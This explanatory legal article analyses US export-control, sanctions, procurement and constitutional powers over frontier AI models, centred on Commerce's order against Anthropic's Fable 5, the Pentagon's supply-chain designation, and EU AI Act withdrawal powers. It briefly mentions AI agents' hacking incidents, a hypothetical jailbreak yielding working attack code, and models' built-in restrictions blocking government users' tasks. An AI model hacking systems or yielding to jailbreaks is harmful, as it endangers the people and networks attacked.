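Licence requirements normally come from published rules, but an is-informed letter can impose one directly on a single company. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the requirement even to goods already in transit. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Public restrictions often follow the letters. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign person worldwide.

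### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Act defines neither term. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that BIS stopped sorting technologies into the two categories because doing so had delayed controls. Lutnick therefore had wide latitude to treat a frontier model as such a technology.

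The procedure is more demanding. Federal agencies must first identify the technology together, considering how far other countries have developed it, whether controls would work and how they would affect American development. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce can then publish a rule or impose an interim control, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

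Lutnick's other authority was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Russia's GRU as an example. A different section covers civilian spy agencies. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic was unlikely to be able to reopen the models by applying for a licence.

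### The government's argument

The order reached what Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called "the mere usage of cutting-edge AI models". For that to be lawful, the government needs three claims to hold:

1. The model is an item that the law lets Commerce control.
2. A foreign person who uses the model receives an export of it.
3. Commerce can impose the licence requirement immediately by letter.

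The strength of the argument depends on who the foreign person is and what they receive. Four examples cover most of the people affected:

| Person | What they receive | Type of export, if it is one |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer who works with the weights in San Francisco | The weights | Deemed export to France |
| A Canadian customer in Toronto who sends a prompt | An answer | Export to Canada |
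| A Canadian student in Boston who sends a prompt | An answer | Deemed export to Canada |
| A foreign user who asks how to build a controlled item | An answer containing controlled information | Either, depending on where the user is |

### What kind of item is a model?

Section 744.22 applies to any item under the regulations, even if it isn't on the government's list of controlled products. Fable 5 still had to be software or technology, because the regulations don't cover information that is neither.

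Both possible classifications of the model, software and technology, cause the government a problem. If it is software, the deemed-export rule covers only its source code, which Anthropic doesn't show to users. If it is technology, the rule covers more, but Commerce must identify the other item the information is needed for. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the letter didn't identify one. According to the law firm, classifying the model as technology would also be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

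The government's best precedent is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Besides limiting chip exports, the rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list as technology. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it stopped enforcing it. The regulations still contained a paragraph on foreign-made model weights on April 7, 2026, although commentators often describe the rule as gone.

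The rule is evidence that BIS has considered weights to be technology. It is an awkward precedent for the administration, though, because the administration said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The rule also controlled only weights, so it did not cover customers who use a model without receiving its weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exception for published software, which the regulations don't cover. This seems a weak defence for Fable 5. Software counts as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, but Anthropic sold the use of its model and kept the weights private. The exception fits open-weight models much better, so officials would have less power over a model that anyone can copy than over one that stays on its developer's servers, unless BIS made a special rule,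 as it has for some encryption software and files for making guns.

### The engineer who handles the weights

The French engineer is the government's strongest example. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit export controls most clearly because they are "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review also says that giving someone access to weights is probably a release.

A court could treat model weights as object code, since a computer can run them but a person can't readily understand them. Sharing them with a foreign employee in the United States then wouldn't be a deemed export. The Diffusion Rule makes that outcome less likely, because BIS classed weights as technology.

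The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees who used the models but had no access to the weights. Legally, they were in much the same position as customers.

### The user abroad

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model returns text and the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software this way isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

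BIS can change its position, but courts normally expect an agency to acknowledge and explain the change. Mayer Brown's reading is that Lutnick simply assumed in his letter that the power existed.

The government has a better case if the weights go abroad. Sending a copy to a German data centre for Amazon's Bedrock service is a transmission out of the United States. The regulations exempt technology stored abroad under end-to-end encryption, but a model must be decrypted to run, so the exemption may not cover a working copy. Commerce therefore had a plausible basis for making Anthropic and Amazon remove their foreign copies, though customers in Germany could still have used the model on American servers.

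Officials could reply that a customer can use the model's answers to copy it, a process called distillation, and Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from it. The distillation argument is also much stronger for a customer who sends millions of carefully chosen requests than for one who wants help with a contract, so it would justify limits on bulk use. Even a successful copy is a new model that doesn't reveal the original's weights.

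The government could also cite a rule on software keys. Since December 2024, the regulations have required the same permission for a licence key as for the software it unlocks. Anthropic gives business customers a digital key for sending requests to its models, so officials could argue that giving one to a Canadian company is an export. But the rule seems to be written for software that customers install themselves. If it also covered online services, it would largely undo the cloud opinions, which BIS hasn't withdrawn.

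### The foreign user inside the United States

The government's case is weakest for the Canadian student in Boston. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and the student sees neither. The argument about keys doesn't help the government, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover keys and nothing has left the country. Harvard Law Review concludes that if using a model isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States.

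This part of the order was probably the main reason Americans lost access, because Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality. If the order had covered only people abroad, the company could have tried to block all foreign locations and keep the models running in the United States, though some users would have disguised their location.

### Answers that contain controlled information

Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, since the law defines technology as information necessary for developing or using other items. Users receive these answers, so this argument doesn't depend on whether access to the model is a release.

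The category is narrower than it sounds. Mayer Brown points out that the regulations use "required" where the statute has "necessary", and BIS defines "required" as covering only information that is peculiarly responsible for a controlled item's special abilities. Instructions for building intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's commands, might qualify, but general help with programming wouldn't. The regulations also exempt information that is published or that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Some of the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5 were already public.

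This theory gives the government a reasonable basis for requiring filters on particular answers, but a much weaker one for blocking a whole model. Harvard Law Review observes that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models and didn't mention their answers. An answer that nobody has requested yet is at most potential access to technology. In Rozenshtein's view, the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work well enough, a factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

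### Could a letter do this at once?

BIS can clearly impose a licence requirement by letter, since both provisions Lutnick cited mention this. It is less clear whether Commerce had met the conditions for sending such a letter.

Section 4817 applies to technology that agencies have identified through the joint process. There is no public sign that they had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which had been out for three days. Four House members asked about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for emergencies that can't wait for public comment. But the text allows them only for technology that agencies have identified, so Commerce still seems to need to complete that step, even if interim controls save it the time needed to write a regulation.

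Commerce invited comments in 2018 on whether to control 14 broad fields, including AI. That invitation would be hard to count as a comment period for two models released eight years later.

S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the lack of an interagency review by saying that is-informed letters don't necessarily need the review that licence applications get. That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't address section 4817, where Congress required the agencies to work together.

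Commerce also can't use section 4817 to control the kinds of "informational materials" that a separate law on economic sanctions protects, such as books, films and news reports. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify. It says the export regulations lack this protection, but Congress wrote it into the provision that Lutnick cited. The argument fits answers, which people read, better than weights, and it wouldn't affect an order based only on section 744.22.

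That section is the stronger of Lutnick's two authorities because it doesn't require agencies to identify the technology first. Mayer Brown also thinks the risk has some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks. A Russian or Chinese intelligence officer could pose as an ordinary customer almost anywhere, which is a reason not to limit the control to Russia and China.

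But the power covers "specific exports", and Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown called this unprecedented. If the risk of a spy posing as a customer were enough to justify such an order, BIS could stop worldwide sales of almost any useful software by letter. On June 26, Lutnick exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, which showed that a narrower order was possible.

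### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Its supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips over the internet. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use, because otherwise BIS wouldn't need the new power.

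The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and the House's opinion in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The bill is more persuasive when read with the cloud opinions, because BIS had reached the same view of its powers on its own.

The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Even if it became law, it would apply only to items the export regulations already cover, so Commerce would still have to show that a model is one of them.

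### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, sued the government in Washington on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. Anthropic wasn't a party to the case.

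Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes, one on economic emergencies and one on how agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that the order restricted informational materials. It wanted the court to suspend the order during the case and ultimately cancel it.

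The case would have been a good test of the government's claim about users abroad. Legion's Canadian developers had no access to the weights, and nobody had suggested they were connected to a foreign military. But Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

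### What the withdrawal left open

Lutnick didn't concede any of the legal points when he withdrew the controls on June 30. He wrote that a licence was no longer required for exports of the models, "including deemed export", as quoted by Fox Business. This wording implies that he still thought the law allowed such a requirement. His letter of June 26, quoted by Axios, used similar wording. He based the withdrawal on a new assessment of the risks, so a different assessment could lead to another order.

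Kessler said much the same in July when asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with its voluntary review. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers have to take that seriously even if they think they would win in court, because an order takes effect long before a judge can rule on it. Export law also limits what a court can review.

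It is unclear how far Commerce would take its new reading of the law. Mayer Brown warns that the order, read broadly, could require any company selling AI services to foreigners over the internet to have licences. A narrower interpretation is that Commerce was concerned only with models unusually good at cyberattacks.

Commerce could give a future order a stronger legal basis by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that BIS hasn't yet permanently classified. Every developer would then know which abilities require a licence, and the rule would largely settle whether a model with those abilities is a controlled item. Commerce would still have to show that using a model over the internet is an export, unless Congress gave it power over remote access.

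## What other powers does the US government have, and what limits them?

The US government has several other powers it could use against a frontier model, but none clearly lets it require clearance for every release or take an American model off the US market. Most cover only foreign dealings, defence supplies or the government's own purchases. The Constitution limits all of them, and in 2026 two courts disagreed about how far it protected Anthropic.

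### Emergency economic powers

Most American economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

Cyberattacks by a foreign government using an American model could meet that test, but an accident inside an American laboratory probably couldn't. The Treasury has already used sanctions to stop companies from providing some cloud-based services to Russia, as Harvard Law Review notes. IEEPA may therefore fit hosted models better than export law does, but it gives the president no general power over sales to Americans.

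IEEPA also has an exception, the Berman Amendment, that stops the president from using the Act to restrict trade in books, films, news and other informational materials in any format. Congress passed the amendment in 1988 and later widened it. In 2020 President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, but two federal judges blocked the main restrictions, partly because of this exception. Congress later passed a separate statute on TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025.

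A chatbot's written answers look much like informational materials. Working attack code fits that category less well, and model weights fit it even less well because nobody reads them.

### Foreign technology in American networks

IEEPA is also a legal basis for Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019. The order lets the Commerce Department ban or restrict American dealings in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction if those dealings pose an unacceptable security risk.

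In June 2024 the department used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky could keep sending updates to existing customers until September 29. The ban is the closest precedent for taking software off the American market on security grounds.

Commerce could probably do the same to a hosted Chinese model and tell American cloud companies to stop offering open-weight Chinese models. The order is of little use against Claude or ChatGPT, because their makers are American. Harvard Law Review adds that the order covers technology coming into the country, whereas the Fable 5 order covered exports.

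### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

Presidents normally use the Act to increase supply, so withdrawing a product would be an unusual use of it. Officials could argue that allocation includes reserving a model for defence work. But the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without causing hardship. A model isn't scarce in the usual sense, because using it doesn't deplete it, although the chips that run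 it may be scarce.

The Act is better suited to monitoring, because it lets officials demand information about the industries that defence depends on. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for large training runs relied on this power.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits on military use. No court has decided whether the Act lets the government demand a changed product or only buy the one a company already sells.

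### Invention secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent might harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who disobeys an order can lose the patent and go to prison. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device, but the government withdrew the order after academics protested.

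A secrecy order could stop a developer from describing a new training method, but only if the developer had applied for a patent. Developers protect their weights by keeping them private, so they do not need to apply for one.

### Government purchasing

Two statutes let agencies exclude a supplier that creates a "supply chain risk" for government computer systems. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers federal agencies more generally. Agencies can extend an exclusion to subcontractors but can't use it to stop sales to the public. The nearest precedent for using these statutes against a frontier developer is the case of Anthropic.

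| Power | Clearance | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | For foreign customers at most | Reports on dealings with foreigners | Foreign access at most |
| Executive Order 13873 | For models from foreign adversaries | As a condition of selling in the United States | Yes, for those models, but not downloaded copies |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | Yes, through demands for information | Doubtful |
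| Invention secrecy | Can delay a patent, not a model's release | No | No |
| Purchasing | For models the government buys | As a contract condition | From government systems and contractors' government work |

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an advance ban on speech, such as an order not to publish an article. American courts are usually more hostile to these bans than to punishing speech afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case when similar information appeared elsewhere.

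If releasing a model counts as speech, clearance is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the government could ban publication of AI research only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts would be more willing to accept a licensing scheme for models if it had procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban and prove that the film was unprotected speech.

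The secret US framework for reviewing models would do badly by that standard if it became compulsory, because developers can't read the criteria and don't receive a binding decision that they could appeal.

### Are weights, answers or access speech?

The main precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech. Three years later, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* and held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

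The panel stressed that it wasn't treating all software as speech. The full court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore influential but not binding.

Its reasoning is hard to apply to weights. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but they learn very little from reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

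The best argument that weights are speech is that films are speech, even though people need a machine to read a film file, just as they do with weights. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them. But weights produce output that depends on what the user asks for, while a film file delivers one fixed work. Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs as speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it.

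A model's answers have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably covers text that a person uses a model to create, although the right belongs to the person, not the model. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a Florida judge declined to rule that its chatbot's output was speech.

Cutting off access also affects people's right to receive information. The government's best reply is that it is restricting a capability, not an opinion. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok statute, it applied a fairly lenient test because the government's main concern was China's access to users' data, regardless of what they said. Lutnick's stated reason for the Fable 5 order, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, was similar. If officials cut off a model because they disliked its political answers,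 they would have to meet a much stricter test.

Such cases often end before a court decides the speech question. In 2012 the group Defense Distributed posted files for 3D-printing guns, then removed them the next year after a State Department warning. It sued in 2015, failed to get the rules suspended and settled in 2018. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a federal judge in the Western District of Texas dismissed a second suit without deciding whether the files were speech, mainly because the department no longer regulated them. Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5 also ended when the government changed course. A developer that sues may therefore get its model back without a ruling that clarifies the law for other developers.

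### Due process and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away liberty or property. A company can usually expect notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. Courts weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, for example when a warning would let a suspected terrorist group move its money.

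The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer would have a good claim if officials seized its weights and used them, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. A shutdown is harder to challenge this way because the developer keeps the weights. Courts look at how much the company lost, what it could reasonably have expected and what kind of measure the government took.

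A takings claim over Fable 5's 19 days offline would probably fail. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that even a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A company whose main product was banned indefinitely would have a better case. The Invention Secrecy Act avoids some of this uncertainty by giving inventors a separate right to claim compensation.

### Authority from Congress and court review

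An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a general approval scheme for AI models would need a new statute.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, although the Act lets the president "regulate" imports. Officials would have at least as much trouble finding a general power to license AI in a statute that never mentions AI. The government could argue that Congress writes security laws broadly on purpose, so that officials can respond to new threats, but the ruling shows that this argument has limits.

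Court review of export controls is unusually narrow. Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court cancel a decision that is unreasonable, breaks a statute or skips a required step. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from that review.

A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court called the second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. If Anthropic had challenged the Fable 5 order, its strong argument that using a hosted model isn't an export might still have failed to meet that higher standard.

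### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A contract dispute tested the limits on purchasing powers much more fully. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses".

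Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI can do. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but objected to a supplier having a veto over the military.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump posted on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

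Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under both procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company that had ever received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the 2018 Act, refused to suspend the other designation. The court reasoned that the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

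### The August judgment

On August 27, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In a memo, the Pentagon had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for raising the company's risk level. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term in private. Lin wasn't persuaded, because agencies had worked under the restrictions for two years and recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

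The security case was also weak on the facts. The four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access the copies it supplies to Pentagon systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden faults. Lin replied that many other suppliers could also hide faults in an update. Because Anthropic can't access the Pentagon's copies, it also couldn't switch them off if another agency ordered it to withdraw Claude.

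Officials also didn't act as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later discussed using Mythos Preview for sensitive work.

Lin also found that the designation violated the statute. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which she took to mean covert acts, not an open disagreement over a contract. The record contained no explanation of why milder measures wouldn't work, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

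On due process, Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Under that decision, the government had to give such a company notice and the unclassified evidence against it before labelling it, unless there was a particular need for urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after suing.

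Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin cancelled the designation and barred agencies from carrying out the measures, but she left the Pentagon free to choose a different AI supplier.

### The opposite ruling in Washington

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The wording of the statutes partly explains the difference. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a system. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so the restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into Claude could count as manipulation.

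The majority noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had given such incidents less weight. The refusals she considered happened at a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the operation.

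Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licence terms could now make a supplier a security risk. That worry is reasonable, since most software licences restrict what customers can do. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

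The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also found that the company had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Lin considered a wider set of measures, including the president's order and the ban on contractors, but the two courts still interpreted many of the same events differently.

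On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

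The government's appeal against Lin's March order was still before the Ninth Circuit in October, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal the August judgment too. In practice, the situation is much as MeriTalk described it in April. Anthropic can't get Pentagon contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors can still use Claude elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it.

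### An order based on a real safety finding

Neither ruling prevents the government from acting against a dangerous model. Lin objected to penalties whose stated reasons didn't match the evidence. Suppose CAISI found that a simple jailbreak made a model write working attack code, showed the developer its results and asked it to suspend that function. If the developer refused and officials then used a valid legal power to suspend the function, a court would have little reason to suspect retaliation, even if the developer had often criticised the government. If people were in immediate danger, officials could give their full explanation after the suspension.

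The Fable 5 order falls between that example and the Pentagon's designation. Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions. But they gave the company 90 minutes and no description of the threat, and restricted every foreign customer. Anthropic could have pointed to the earlier feud as evidence of retaliation. The government would then have had to show that it would have made the same decision anyway.

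Anthropic's other arguments would have been weaker against an export order than they were against the Pentagon. Courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries, so a due process claim over lost exports would be difficult. Lin could also cancel the designation under the APA because it broke the statute, but courts can't use the APA to review an export order.

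A sound finding that a model is dangerous doesn't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted. The Pentagon can't use a procurement statute to take a model off public sale, and the Treasury can't use IEEPA to stop purely domestic sales. To stop an American company from selling a model to Americans, officials would have to persuade the company, win in court under ordinary law, such as consumer protection law, or get a new statute from Congress.

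## What can other governments order?

The European Union and China have clearer legal powers over AI models than the United States does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. By early December 2026, the Commission had only asked for information. China makes companies register chatbots before the public can use them. Britain relies on voluntary tests, and South Korea can issue orders backed by small fines. Italy has acted against two chatbots under privacy law.

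### The EU's procedure for models

The strictest duties in the EU AI Act apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. By default, a model falls into this group once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations to the group. The developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's answer, so these rules don't amount to clearance.

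National authorities supervise most products built on AI models, but only the European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on the models themselves, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and uses its formal powers if those fall short, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

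| Step | What the Commission needs | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to check whether the developer is complying | The legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | The reasons and deadline for giving access |
| Request to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | A hearing, and a chance to offer binding commitments |
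| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" | A hearing, except in an emergency |
| Fine (Article 101) | A breach or refusal that was intentional or negligent | Preliminary findings, at least 21 days to reply, and court review |

The EU amended the Act in 2026, but mainly changed other rules. The rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 or later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The current text shows no changes to the four articles in the table, and the powers over models took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

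*Article 92* mentions access to source code for evaluations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds access to the weights and as much access as the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers are doing. CAISI, by contrast, has to negotiate for access to American models.

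*Article 93* uses the word "request" even for a withdrawal. But under *Article 101*, a developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion. That makes the request close to an order, though a company that expected to earn more from the model than the fine could refuse and pay it.

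The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a specific safeguard, but the Act sets no such condition for a withdrawal, a much harsher measure. A developer would probably argue that a withdrawal needs at least as much evidence, and EU law's general requirement that official measures be proportionate would support that argument.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that developers also have the procedural rights EU law gives makers of ordinary products. Officials must state their exact grounds, explain how to appeal and normally allow at least 10 working days for a reply. In an emergency they can act first, but they must let the company respond soon afterwards. Anthropic got far less time and no such explanation in the Fable 5 case.

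According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wanted to keep selling its model would have to ask the court for a temporary suspension.

The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only preliminary evidence that the developer broke the Act.

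A developer would have good grounds to challenge that power. The Act's articles on models don't mention interim measures, and the Commission created them in rules meant to fill in procedural details. The Court of Justice has held that such rules can't add to the law they implement. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the original breach.

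### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents two days before its powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By September 1, it had sent requests to more than 30 companies around the world (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

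Officials also began to mention their strongest power in public. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He said it was high time for the developers to get their advanced models under control.

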